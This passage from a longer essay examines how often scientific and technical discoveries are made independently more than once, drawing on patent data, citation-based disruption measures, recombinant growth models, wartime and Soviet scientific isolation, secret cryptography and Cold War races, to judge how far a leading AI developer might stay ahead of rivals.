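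Clancy says he assumes that the chance of someone finding a missing result is the same every year, and the share still missing depends heavily on this assumption. With a constant chance of 2.5% a year, 60% of results would still be missing after twenty years. If the chance starts at 2.5% but grows by a tenth each year, because related research makes the result easier to find, only 22% would be missing. If it shrinks by a tenth each year, because the field moves on to other things, 80% would be missing.

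Averaging over different ideas can also mislead. Suppose a tenth of ideas are popular and have a 16% chance of being found each year, while the rest have a 1% chance, so the average is still 2.5%. After twenty years, 74% of all ideas would be missing, compared with 60% if every idea had a 2.5% chance, but researchers would have found 97% of the popular ones. Using a single average therefore overstates the chance that researchers will find an ordinary idea and greatly understates it for a popular one.

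The period each rate covers matters just as much. Clancy treats 2–3% as a yearly chance, and points out that if it covers two years of work, the share still missing after twenty years rises to 74–82%. But for proteins, the 3% chance of losing the race covers only the two to six months between uploading a structure and publishing it. If that wait is four months, the yearly chance is nearly 9%, and only 16% of structures would still be missing after twenty years. That figure is probably too low, because rival teams tend to start at about the same time, when a protein first becomes interesting or feasible, so the chance of a second discovery is likely highest around the time of the first.

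Patent rejections give a rough measure of how often inventions are repeated later. Cotropia and Schwartz found that examiners had cited about 14% of 1.4 million US patents when rejecting a later application as not new. Applicants can often overcome such a rejection by narrowing their claims. Clancy estimates from other data that at most 57% of these rejections defeat the application, which implies that at most about 8% of patents are reinvented within a decade. If the 0.02% from the interference cases were a yearly chance, it would add up to only 0.2% over ten years.

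The estimate for later reinvention is about forty times what a constant chance would predict. Part of the gap must come from the measures, since some of the rejected applicants had probably seen the earlier patent and tried to adapt it. Other people might have reinvented something but searched the records first and stopped. The check is too weak to give a rate, but it suggests that counting simultaneous applications can badly understate later reinvention.

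Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those that turn out to be important but didn't look it beforehand, because few people were trying to make them. A method needed to build advanced AI could be one of these, even though everyone can see that advanced AI itself would matter. If the leader keeps secret a method that everyone else thinks is a dead end, its competitors could be stuck for years.

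### Searching the whole literature for breakthroughs

Two recent studies look for multiples among breakthroughs in particular, using citations across millions of papers. Both start from the disruption index, which is supposed to show whether a paper replaced the work it was built on. For a given paper, let $N_i$ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, $N_j$ the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and $N_k$ the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The index is

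$$D=\frac{N_i-N_j}{N_i+N_j+N_k}.$$

$D$ is 1 if everyone who cites a new paper stops citing the work that came before it, and negative, possibly as low as −1, if they all cite the older work too. Most papers score close to zero because far more people cite a paper's references than cite the paper itself.

In a preprint, Li and colleagues argue that a paper with a high score has mainly displaced its most-cited reference. They therefore count two high-scoring papers with the same most-cited reference as the same discovery, because both displaced the same older work. Their standard example is Alan Turing's 1937 paper on computable numbers, which displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on the limits of formal proof. Alonzo Church had reworked the same results by another method in 1936.

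They applied this rule to 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020, each with a disruption index above 0.2 and at least 100 citations. As in Merton's and Simonton's lists, discoveries with many discoverers were more common than a Poisson distribution predicts, and they found the same long tail in the Protein Data Bank. They conclude that breakthroughs are made by several discoverers rather than one, and are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

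The long tail is believable because it appears in four quite different collections. But uneven interest in problems can produce a long tail by itself, without making any particular discovery inevitable.

The rule for deciding that two papers made the same discovery is also too loose. Li and colleagues support it by showing that a high-scoring paper and its most-cited reference belong to the same field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% if fields were assigned at random. But their fields are as broad as "molecular biology", so two papers can share a field without sharing a discovery. Another of their examples is the 1998 paper by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz on "small-world" networks, which displaced Stanley Milgram's 1967 article on chains of acquaintances. Under the rule, any other disruptive, well-cited paper that drew mainly on Milgram's article would count as a second discovery of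 what Watts and Strogatz found, whatever its topic. A common reference is good evidence of a shared cause, but it doesn't show that two papers reached the same result or that the later authors hadn't read the earlier paper.

Even a perfect list of multiples would not establish that breakthroughs are inevitable because, like the older lists, it would leave out singletons and problems that nobody solved. In *Multiple discoveries, inevitability, and scientific realism*, the philosophers Tambolo and Cevolani (2021) accept that inferring inevitability from multiple discovery is intuitively attractive but argue against relying on it. Li and colleagues themselves write that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen, and anyone forecasting a lag needs to predict the timing.

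*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2026) tries to fix a further problem with the disruption index, which is that a single citation between two simultaneous discoveries can sharply lower a paper's score. Suppose that papers A and B report the same discovery, and that 100 later papers cite them both and nothing older. If neither cites the other, each has an index of 1. Now suppose that B's authors add a citation to A just before publication. All 100 later papers now cite both B and one of its references, so they move from $N_i$ to $N_j$, and B's index falls from 1 to −1, although its findings haven't changed. The University of Virginia's *A New Measure of Scientific Disruption Provides an Innovative Way to Identify and Credit Research Breakthroughs* points out that if A and B cite each other, both can receive the lowest score.

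Among Hill and Stein's races, a third of the losing papers cited the winner. The share was under 14% when the two papers came out less than a month apart and 64% when the gap was more than eight months. This is a serious problem for Li and colleagues' method, which starts by discarding every paper with a low index. If other fields are similar, the filter would tend to remove the later paper in a true multiple, and do so more often when the gap was longer. So Li and colleagues probably count some pairs that aren't multiples and miss some that are, and nobody knows which error is larger.

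Kim and colleagues replace the index with a method borrowed from language processing. A program takes many random walks from paper to paper through the citation network and produces two lists of numbers for each paper. The "past vector" represents the work that the paper builds on, and the "future vector" represents the work that builds on it. A paper counts as disruptive if its two vectors point in very different directions. To find multiples, the program looks for papers with nearly the same future vector, since later researchers should use two versions of one discovery in similar ways. A single citation between two such papers makes little difference, because the vectors depend on the whole surrounding network.

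The new measure identifies Nobel Prize–winning papers better than the old index does, and it detects known simultaneous discoveries. But it could count complementary papers as duplicates. If one paper describes a new microscope and another describes how to prepare samples for it, the same people may cite both for years. The measure is therefore more useful for finding possible duplicates than for estimating how often duplication occurs.

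Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied this method to AI, using 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Huang found 483,809 pairs of papers from the same year with no shared authors and very similar future vectors. Only 162 pairs remained after Huang required each paper to have a clear topic and at least three citations from other ICLR papers, and only four of those had both papers on the same topic. Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are much rarer in AI than in physics, and suggests that this is because AI researchers habitually post preprints. If so, many of the missing multiples would be what Merton called interrupted ones.

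If that explanation is right, the low count reflects fast communication, and AI researchers may be as close behind one another as physicists are. A developer that kept its results secret would then face more duplication than Huang found. The count is also probably too low, because it ignores citations from outside ICLR and leaves out the third of papers that had no clear topic. Huang also confirms a pair only if neither paper cites the other, which excludes rivals who learned of each other in time to add a reference.

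## Different inventions that follow from one new technique

A new technique can lead to a rush of discoveries that are all different. Once the light bulb existed, inventors could put it in desk lamps, spotlights and headlights. These inventions shared a cause, but they aren't multiples, so none of the rates in the last section would include them.

### Counting combinations

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. In the simplest version, researchers combine ideas in pairs, and $A$ ideas make $A(A-1)/2$ pairs. Five ideas make 10 pairs. A sixth idea can pair with each of the first five, which adds 5 more pairs, and a 101st idea adds 100.

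Most combinations of ideas are useless. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on Weitzman's model, gives "chicken ice cream" as an example and assumes that only 1% of pairs work. A stock of 100 ideas makes 4,950 pairs, of which about 49 work. Adding those brings the stock to 149 ideas, which makes another 6,076 untried pairs, of which about 61 work. Growth looks unremarkable for a few more rounds and then accelerates sharply. One round has more than 1.5 million untried pairs, and the next has more than 150 million.

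Testing possible inventions takes effort. Edison tried thousands of materials before he found a filament that worked in his light bulb. If each test cost \$1 million, the entire output of the US economy in 2020 would have paid for about 21 million tests.

Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write out what happens when research money runs short. Let $H$ be the number of new pairs in a period and $R$ the research budget, so that researchers can spend $R/H$ on each pair. If $\pi(R/H)$ is the chance that a pair works at that level of spending, the expected number of successes is

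$$H\,\pi(R/H).$$

With very many pairs, the spending on each, $R/H$, is tiny, and the chance of success is roughly proportional to it, at $cR/H$. The expected number of successes is then $H\times cR/H=cR$, which doesn't depend on $H$, so another million untried pairs would make no difference. Weitzman concluded that growth ultimately depends less on having ideas than on turning them into something usable. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, makes the same observation about the model and asks what happened to the insight that combinations matter.

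Weitzman's count treats all ideas alike, so it better explains why invention might speed up than why inventions cluster around one technique. Clustering requires some ideas to combine with more of the existing ideas than others do. If there are 100 existing ideas, an ordinary new idea that works with 1% of them leads to one invention, while a technique that works with 20% leads to 20, which may all come soon after it.

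Such a burst might end because the best combination so far becomes harder to beat. In Jones's model, combinations differ in quality, and a new one is useful only if it is better than the best so far. The essay illustrates this with quality that follows a bell curve centred on zero. When the best scores 0, one combination in two is better. When it scores 1, about one in six is better, and when it scores 5, fewer than one in three million are. If the pool of combinations stayed the same, improvements would come quickly at first and then become rare. In Jones's model, however, the pool also grows explosively, and the two effects offset each other to give steady growth.

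### An urn that gains new colours

The "adjacent possible" is the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for everything one step away from what already exists. Online video sharing wasn't in it when modems ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) models the idea with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for something that people might do or make, such as a song or an invention, and drawing a ball means that somebody does it. The ball then goes back with $\rho$ extra balls of the same colour. If nobody had drawn that colour before, $\nu+1$ more balls go in as well, each of a different colour not yet in the urn.

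Suppose $\rho$ is 3, $\nu$ is 1, and the urn starts with one red ball, one blue and one green. Somebody draws the red ball and puts it back with three more reds. Because red is a novelty, they also add a yellow ball and a white one. The urn now holds eight balls, four of them red. If the next draw is red again, they add only three more reds, and the chance of drawing a novelty after that falls from 4 in 8 to 4 in 11. If the next draw is yellow, they add three more yellows, along with a pink ball and a grey one that nobody could have drawn at the start.

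The long-run behaviour follows from counting the balls. Suppose the urn started with $N_0$ colours, and that after $N$ draws people have drawn $D$ different ones. The chance that the next draw is a novelty is

$$\frac{N_0+\nu D}{N_0+\rho N+(\nu+1)D},$$

where the top line counts colours nobody has drawn and the bottom line counts all the balls. If $\rho$ is larger than $\nu$, $D$ eventually becomes small compared with $N$, and the chance gets close to $\nu D/\rho N$. $D$ then grows in proportion to $N^{\nu/\rho}$. With the numbers above the power is one third, so it takes eight times as many draws to double the number of colours.

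Linguists call this slowing growth Heaps' law, which describes how the number of different words grows as a text gets longer. Tria and colleagues found it in texts, songs played on a music site, edits to Wikipedia and the tags people attach to photographs and files online. The urn also reproduces Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and most are rare. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) contrasts this urn with an older one, Hoppe's, in which new colours appear but don't lead to others. The number of colours in Hoppe's urn grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws, which doesn't fit Heaps' law.

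Neither law describes bunching in time, and the basic urn doesn't produce bunching of related colours. Yellow and white go into the urn as a result of red, but they are no more likely than blue to be drawn next. Tria and colleagues therefore sorted the colours into families and made a colour more likely to be drawn if it was related to the previous one. *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023) calls this version the urn model with semantic triggering. The model matches the records, where edits to related Wikipedia pages, or plays of songs by the same writer, came closer together than they did when the researchers shuffled the order at random.

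This is weak evidence about inventions. The extended urn produces clusters of related draws because its designers gave those draws extra weight, so a good match with the data doesn't show that one novelty caused the next. A concert tour could send thousands of people to a band's songs in the same week without any song leading to another. The listeners were also finding existing songs rather than creating something new, as inventors do. Tria and colleagues only speculate that the model might apply to technology.

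### The search for waves of innovation

Economists have argued about bunching in real inventions since the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter published *Business Cycles* in 1939. He argued that a radical innovation opens a new industry and attracts many imitators and improvers, who lift the economy until competition erodes the profits. He used this to explain several economic cycles, including the waves of about fifty years that the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev had reported in prices and output. Later economists took the theory to mean that major innovations themselves come in clusters about fifty years apart.

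Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, argues that Schumpeter never claimed this. Improvements could swarm around the motor car even if the motor car and other radical innovations arrived at random. De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, interpret Schumpeter's theory as requiring a cluster of basic innovations to start each upswing. They report that the economist Simon Kuznets complained in 1940 that Schumpeter had neither shown that such clusters exist nor explained why they would.

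Gerhard Mensch argued in 1975 that inventions reach the market in clusters because firms neglect radical ideas while their existing products are doing well, and turn to them only when a depression has ruined their profits. Inventions that have been waiting for years are then launched together. Christopher Freeman, John Clark and Luc Soete objected that Mensch had taken his data from a book that was mostly about inventions rather than their first commercial use, and that was never meant as a representative sample. They found much weaker clustering, mainly at the beginning of upswings.

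Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, tested the theory more carefully. They merged two existing lists of basic innovations, counted each innovation once, and used the earlier date where the lists disagreed. This gave an annual series from 1764 to 1976, with zero to eight innovations a year.

A series like this will look uneven even if nothing causes clusters. If innovations arrive at random, and the number per decade follows a Poisson distribution with an average of ten, about one decade in twelve will have 15 or more, and about one in fifteen will have 5 or fewer. Over two centuries, the busiest decade will probably have at least three times as many innovations as the quietest.

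The average also rises over time, so Silverberg and Verspagen let it follow a smooth curve,

$$\mu_t=\exp(a+bt+ct^2),$$

where $\mu_t$ is the expected number of innovations in year $t$. In a Poisson model the variance, which measures the scatter around the average, equals $\mu_t$. They compared this with a negative binomial model, in which the variance is $\mu_t+\mu_t^2/s$. It uses the same gamma distribution that represented uneven interest in problems, but here the unevenness is between years. With an average of 2 and a shape $s$ of 4, the variance would be 3 instead of 2.

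The negative binomial model fitted significantly better than Poisson models with the same trend or a more complicated one, so the innovations clustered more than a rising average and chance would explain. But Silverberg and Verspagen found no regular interval between clusters, and no sign that a busy year made the following years busier, so a forecaster can't use the date of the last cluster to predict the next. They concluded that those who attribute long economic waves to clusters of innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

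The absence of knock-on effects is weak evidence against the idea that one technique leads to many inventions, because the series mixes every field together and leaves out lesser inventions such as the desk lamp. A run of electrical inventions could easily go unnoticed among unrelated ones. Silverberg prefers the economist Carlota Perez's version of the theory, which concerns families of related technologies, such as the electrical innovations of the 1870s to 1900. Testing it would require a separate count for each family.

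De Groot and Franses nevertheless found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years in the same data. They tried every length from 1 to 66 years and kept the five that fitted best. With so many tries, some cycles will fit well by chance, and the 13-year and 34-year cycles were not statistically significant once all five were in the model. The 61-year cycle had a p-value of 0.0001, which is too small for the number of tries alone to explain. However, that figure assumes Poisson scatter around a simple exponential trend, and Silverberg and Verspagen had found extra scatter and a more complicated trend. The series also covers only three and a half 61-year cycles. From 1883 the peaks in innovation matched the low points of the economy, as Mensch would expect, but before 1850 the troughs in innovation matched them instead.

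The choice of dates can also create an apparent wave. Depending on the threshold, the telephone dates from 1861, 1876 or 1877, a range of about a third of a fifty-year wave. Suppose two decades have ten innovations each, but four from the first could equally well be dated to the second. A historian who expected a boom in the second decade could in good faith choose the later dates, and would then count six innovations in the first decade and fourteen in the second.

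The choice of what to count can also create apparent clusters. Alfred Kleinknecht combined several lists and counted each innovation once for every list it appeared on, so a few famous innovations could make an ordinary year look like a peak. He and Solomos Solomou also compared periods whose boundaries came from earlier datings of the long waves. Silverberg warns that this may just pick out periods that were busy or quiet by chance.

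Even if the economy moves in waves, that wouldn't show that innovations do. Silverberg and Lehnert built a model economy in which innovations arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and spread as firms invest in new equipment. The model still produced large swings lasting roughly 40 to 60 years, with no fixed period.

### Where language models have sped up discovery

A more direct test is to take one new technique and see whether discovery speeds up in the fields that use it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried this for large language models in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). The importance of individual AI discoveries is hard to judge, so METR looked for a change in the overall rate of public discoveries, with January 2026 as a possible turning point. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes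 probably remain.

| What METR counted | 2025 | 2026 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 confirmed |
| Security flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Security flaws in Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |
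| New preprints in combinatorics | 368 a month | 743 in July | not recorded |

The discovery of security flaws has accelerated sharply, though it is less clear how much AI has contributed. AI accounts for much of the increase at cURL and OpenSSL but is credited with only 1.3% of Microsoft's flaws. Some people may have used AI without saying so, and others may have searched harder without it because they feared that attackers were using it. The new flaws may also be less serious on average, since the more severe categories generally grew more slowly. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws that attackers were known to have exploited rose by 10% on the previous six months, while all reported flaws rose by 45%, although attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw.

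METR thinks mathematics is probably accelerating, but that the acceleration is hard to measure. A doubling of preprints in combinatorics could mean twice as many discoveries or only twice as many papers. Lists of problems that mathematicians drew up in advance are a better measure, and AI helped settle three of the listed problems in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain systems of equations can be reversed, which Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable refuted in three or more dimensions. METR considers these three results weak evidence, because such solutions are rare in any year. Solutions to the many problems left by Paul Erdős have also increased, but the rise began in 2024, and METR can't explain why.

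METR examined seven series and found no clear acceleration in algorithmic optimisation, which means getting the same result with less computation. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, and in 2026 it was still improving at about that pace. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had made five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total speed-up. An AI system cut the record for training an image classifier by about 23%, which is not unusual for that contest. Some of the other series could hardly have shown a change. Figures for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, end in 2025, and nobody has improved the record in a long-running data-compression contest since October 2023.

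METR finds this puzzling because Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in January 2026 that a simple model had improved the best known solution to all five optimisation problems they tried. Ease of checking can't explain the difference between the fields, because anyone can time a program. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on finding security flaws, that language models may suit some problems better than others, that companies may keep improvements secret, or that some fields may have worse data. The first explanation fits Weitzman's model, where the number of successes depends on the research budget once there are more ideas than anyone can test. Anthropic alone promised up to \$100 million in access to one of its models for finding and fixing flaws.

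Part of the difference may come from what the series measure. A new security flaw counts whether or not it is worse than the last one, but a faster algorithm counts only if it beats the record. If researchers try $n$ random solutions of varying quality, the expected number of records along the way is

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1n\approx\ln n+0.58.$$

Doubling the number of tries doubles the number of flaws that researchers find, as long as flaws remain plentiful, but it adds only about 0.7 of a record on average, however many tries came before. A large increase in research effort could therefore be obvious in one field and almost invisible in another. Better search methods would help more than extra tries, so a flat record is still some evidence that language models had not transformed public work on algorithms by August 2026. It is poor evidence about work inside AI companies, which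 METR thinks may be finding improvements faster and not disclosing them.

### One technique in several organisations

Two organisations that share a technique may use it for different things. Five ideas can be combined into 10 pairs, and if two laboratories each test 5 of those pairs at random, they will have 2.5 in common on average. If there are 150 million pairs and each laboratory tests a million at random, on average less than 1% of one laboratory's tests will repeat the other's. A powerful technique can therefore increase the number of discoveries while making each one less likely to be found by more than one laboratory.

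Real laboratories don't choose pairs at random. If two laboratories rank the pairs in the same order and start at the top, they will test the same million. Companies trying to build advanced AI are probably closer to this case, because they have much the same goal and know many of the same methods. Cases of separate groups making the same discovery in AI research would be much better evidence of that than any number of different discoveries.

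The effect on the lag also depends on who has the technique. Suppose the leading developer needs another 12 months to reach advanced AI and its closest rival needs 24. If a new research tool makes both three times as fast, they arrive after 4 and 8 months, and the lag shrinks from 12 months to 4. If only the leader has the tool, it arrives after 4 months and the rival after 24, so the lag grows to 20. Developers can already make access to such tools somewhat unequal. For example, Anthropic has limited how much its publicly available model Claude Fable 5 helps with building frontier language models.

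## Separated scientific communities and secret programmes

Two laboratories may make the same discovery in the same year because they read the same journals, or because the necessary knowledge and tools had existed for a while and somebody competent was bound to use them. It is hard to tell which while scientists are in contact, but wars and governments have sometimes cut them off from one another. If clustering depends on a steady exchange of new ideas, the discoveries of separated groups should diverge, but if existing knowledge and tools are enough, the groups should go on making the same discoveries independently.

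The test is imperfect because two groups that lose contact still have the knowledge they shared before, so their work may stay similar for some years even if the first explanation is right. Their work could also diverge on most problems and still converge on the few that everybody thinks important.

### The First World War

In 1914 scientists in Germany and Austria-Hungary lost most contact with those in Britain and France, and later with those in the United States. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured this loss of contact partly from the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals as they arrived. A German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and about 100 days in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but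 only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept Germans out of many conferences until 1926.

To see how this affected research, Iaria and colleagues took 35,126 papers from 1905 to 1930 and sorted their references to work from the previous five years by whether that work came from the author's own country, another country on the same side, or the enemy side. After 1914 the enemy share fell by 0.22 relative to the home share, which they describe as a decline of about 85%.

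That percentage measures how far the gap between enemy and home citations widened, so it includes a rise in home citations as well as a fall in enemy ones. For the most-cited 1% of research, the same calculation gives a decline of 131%, which would be impossible if it counted only the citations that disappeared. If the three shares add up to one, the figures imply that the enemy share fell by half, from about 26% of recent references to about 13%. That is a large drop, but scientists on each side clearly kept reading some of the other side's new work.

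Scientists might also have read the enemy's wartime research and refused to cite it. However, citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall in the same way, which suggests that ignorance of the newer work mattered more than spite. The results were also much the same when chemists, whose work on poison gas had caused the most resentment, were excluded.

Iaria and colleagues then compared the papers' titles, all translated into English. They used a program that treats two titles as similar if their words tend to appear in the same contexts, so "manifold" counts as close to "topology". For each paper, the program found the most similar recent title from each side. After 1914, similarity to enemy papers fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to papers from home, and did not return to its old level until 1930. Similarity to papers from friendly foreign countries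 did not fall significantly, and papers from neutral countries showed no such change.

This is good evidence that contact had kept the two sides on the same topics. It is weaker evidence about multiples, because papers with similar titles needn't report independent discoveries. A chemist in Berlin might have been extending a paper from Manchester. Once the journals stopped arriving, nobody could write that kind of follow-up, so titles would have become less similar even if the number of independent duplicates had stayed the same.

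Isolation also slowed scientists down. Before the First World War, 32% of American biochemists' citations to the very best research were to work from the enemy side, mainly Germany, whereas American biologists relied more on American work. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. In general, scientists who had relied on the enemy's best work also produced less Nobel-nominated research. If they could easily have worked out the missing German results themselves, the loss should have been small. But a count of papers can't show which German results they failed to reproduce, or how long they would have needed.

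### Soviet and American mathematics

Soviet and Western mathematicians were separated for much longer. The Soviet government restricted foreign travel, letters and publication from 1922 until the country collapsed, more tightly in some periods than in others. In 1936 it ran a campaign against Nikolai Luzin, a Moscow mathematician, accusing him among other things of saving his main results for foreign journals. Afterwards, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian and in the Soviet Union.

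Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, counted Soviet and American papers in each field of mathematics from 1984 to 1989. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, so if both countries had had the same interests, every field would have had about a third as many Soviet papers as American ones. Integral equations had 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one, and statistics had only 0.06.

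Borjas and Doran trace these differences largely to who happened to work where. Andrey Kolmogorov built up a school at Moscow State University from the 1930s and attracted students such as Vladimir Arnold, who later opened a new branch of topology. Americans did much less in those subjects than the size of their profession would suggest. Conversely, an American panel reported in 1961 that the Soviet Union was weaker in algebraic geometry than in any other part of mathematics, and it was still relatively weak there in the 1980s. Such a gap could evidently last for decades even when the field in general was ready for the missing work.

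Lack of contact was only one reason for the differences. Soviet researchers also had less money for subjects that needed equipment, including computer science. Lawrence Shepp, who knew Soviet mathematicians during his long career at Bell Labs, told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous because it would have meant massaging sensitive data.

When Soviet mathematicians began to visit and emigrate around 1990, Americans found that they had missed a good deal. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. A Soviet visitor told him that his compatriots had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled, and citations to papers from before the collapse rose about 40% above their earlier trend. (Some of that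 rise may come from émigrés citing their own old work.)

Soviet and American research also converged in places. Quantum theory was the third most popular field in both countries, with 6.8% of Soviet papers and 5.9% of American ones. Cook and Levin reached their roughly equivalent results in logic on opposite sides of the Iron Curtain. Borjas and Doran also mention NASA's announcement in January 1962 that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and English translations of Soviet journals had reported it in 1960 and 1961, but apparently nobody at NASA had read them.

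The two communities were never fully separate. Americans had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, although Soviet authors often kept their best work for books, which translators mostly ignored. So the comparison can't show what complete isolation would have done.

It also can't show how many important Soviet theorems Americans had proved independently. Clancy suggests checking how many of the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West had a Western equivalent, but he knows of no such study. Taken literally, the low rates of simultaneous discovery in ordinary research imply that two isolated communities would have few results in common. Yet Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the Soviet arrivals greatly increased the total output of mathematics. One possible reason, Clancy thinks, is that Americans had already found the most important results themselves or heard about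 them. Another is that university jobs and journal pages were limited, so the total could have stayed flat even if most of the ideas were new.

### When inventors learn of each other sooner

A change in American patent law had the opposite effect to a war, because it let inventors see each other's work sooner. The Patent Office had waited until it granted a patent to publish the application, but it published most applications filed from 29 November 2000 onwards 18 months after filing. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) compared inventions filed just before and just after that date by counting how often examiners later cited each one when objecting that somebody else's application was obvious or not new.

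For inventions filed within a month of the change, earlier publication cut these objections by roughly 10–13% at the American patent office and 5–10% at the European one. Lück and colleagues also compared patents filed in both places and, separately, tracked changes over time. The three methods gave estimates from 2.9% to 14.3%. The true effect of disclosure could be larger, because inventors who wanted only an American patent could still ask for secrecy. Still, at least 85% of the overlap remained, though some of it was probably imitation.

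Communication therefore stops some duplicate work before it is finished, as Brannigan and Wanner proposed, but it also draws people towards the same problems, which makes duplicates more likely. Suppose two communities in contact share 60 problems, and 5% of these end in a duplicate discovery, giving three duplicates. If they lose contact, they may share only 40 problems, but if 10% of those end in a duplicate because neither side hears that the other has finished, there will be four. The titles from the First World War could show the drift towards different problems, but not whether the number of duplicates rose or fell.

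If a leading AI developer stopped publishing, its competitors might likewise drift towards different methods even as they repeated more of its work.

### A secret discovery made twice

Public-key cryptography is a better test of general readiness, because the second group to discover it didn't know that the first had even tried. People who wanted to exchange coded messages had always needed to share a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in a secret report that this wasn't necessary, although he had no practical way to avoid it. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods within four years. GCHQ didn't make the work public until 1997.

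By then other people had made and published the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, described the general idea in 1976, along with a way for two strangers to agree on a key over an open line. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, invented RSA, which is named after their initials. Like Cocks's method, it relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers.

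| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret messages without a shared secret key | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | about 6 years |
| A system based on factoring | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | about 4 years |
| A way to agree on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | about 2 years |

GCHQ had the factoring system before key agreement, while the Americans published key agreement first, a difference one would expect from independent work. Key agreement was also a multiple discovery within the public research, since Ralph Merkle had been working on it as a student at Berkeley in 1974. The shared causes were old mathematics, cheaper computers and a growing need to protect data on commercial networks.

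GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's system, while researchers working in the open took only about a year to get from Diffie and Hellman's paper to RSA. By most accounts, Cocks found his answer within a day of hearing about the problem. If so, most of GCHQ's delay came from how few people knew about the problem. A secret programme can reach an idea years early and then develop it slowly, because it can't show the idea to everyone who might help.

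This is only one case, and we know about it because GCHQ eventually chose to disclose it. If nobody outside had found public-key cryptography, the agency would have had a much stronger reason to keep it secret. Secret discoveries that nobody repeats are the least likely to become known, so the known cases probably make rediscovery look more common, and faster, than it is.

### Bombs and spacecraft

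Governments have also raced each other towards goals that everyone could see. Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) examines past technology races, including those for nuclear weapons and spaceflight, to judge how far ahead the leaders were. *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's (2014) summary for an online reading group, reports his answer as a few months to a few years. That range fits the second country's lag behind the leader much better than the third's.

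| Achievement | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 (4 years later) | Britain, October 1952 (7 years) |
| Satellite launched on the country's own rocket | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 (4 months) | France, November 1965 (8 years) |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 (10 months) | China, October 2003 (42 years) |
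| Person on the Moon | United States, July 1969 | nobody so far | nobody so far |

France tested a nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964. As with the telephone, the choice of threshold can change the lag a lot. The second country put a person into orbit ten months after the first, but if a brief flight into space is enough, the lag was only about three weeks, because Alan Shepard made one in May 1961. Most governments that could have paid for human spaceflight decided not to, or bought seats on another country's spacecraft, so the 42-year wait for a third country does not mean that its engineers were 42 years behind.

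The Soviet bomb is a poor test of independent discovery, because a Soviet physicist inferred that the Americans and British were already working on one. The programmes did have a shared cause, since German chemists published their evidence for nuclear fission in January 1939 and physicists everywhere could read it. Several countries then began to study whether a bomb was possible. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on fission had stopped appearing. He concluded that physicists there were working on a weapon in secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

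Soviet spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, then passed on details of its work, and Soviet engineers closely followed an American design for their first bomb. After August 1945 everyone also knew that a bomb would work, and Stalin quickly gave the Soviet programme the highest priority. Espionage is often estimated to have saved a year or two, which would put an unaided Soviet bomb in about 1950 or 1951. But these estimates can't easily separate the spies' contribution from the effect of knowing that the Americans had succeeded. Britain's bomb wasn't independent either, because British scientists had worked on the American project during the war.

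Germany started from the same published physics and had some of the world's best physicists, but its wartime project never came close to a bomb. The general state of science and technology in the 1940s made a bomb possible for several countries, but each still had to decide whether to commit the money and people.

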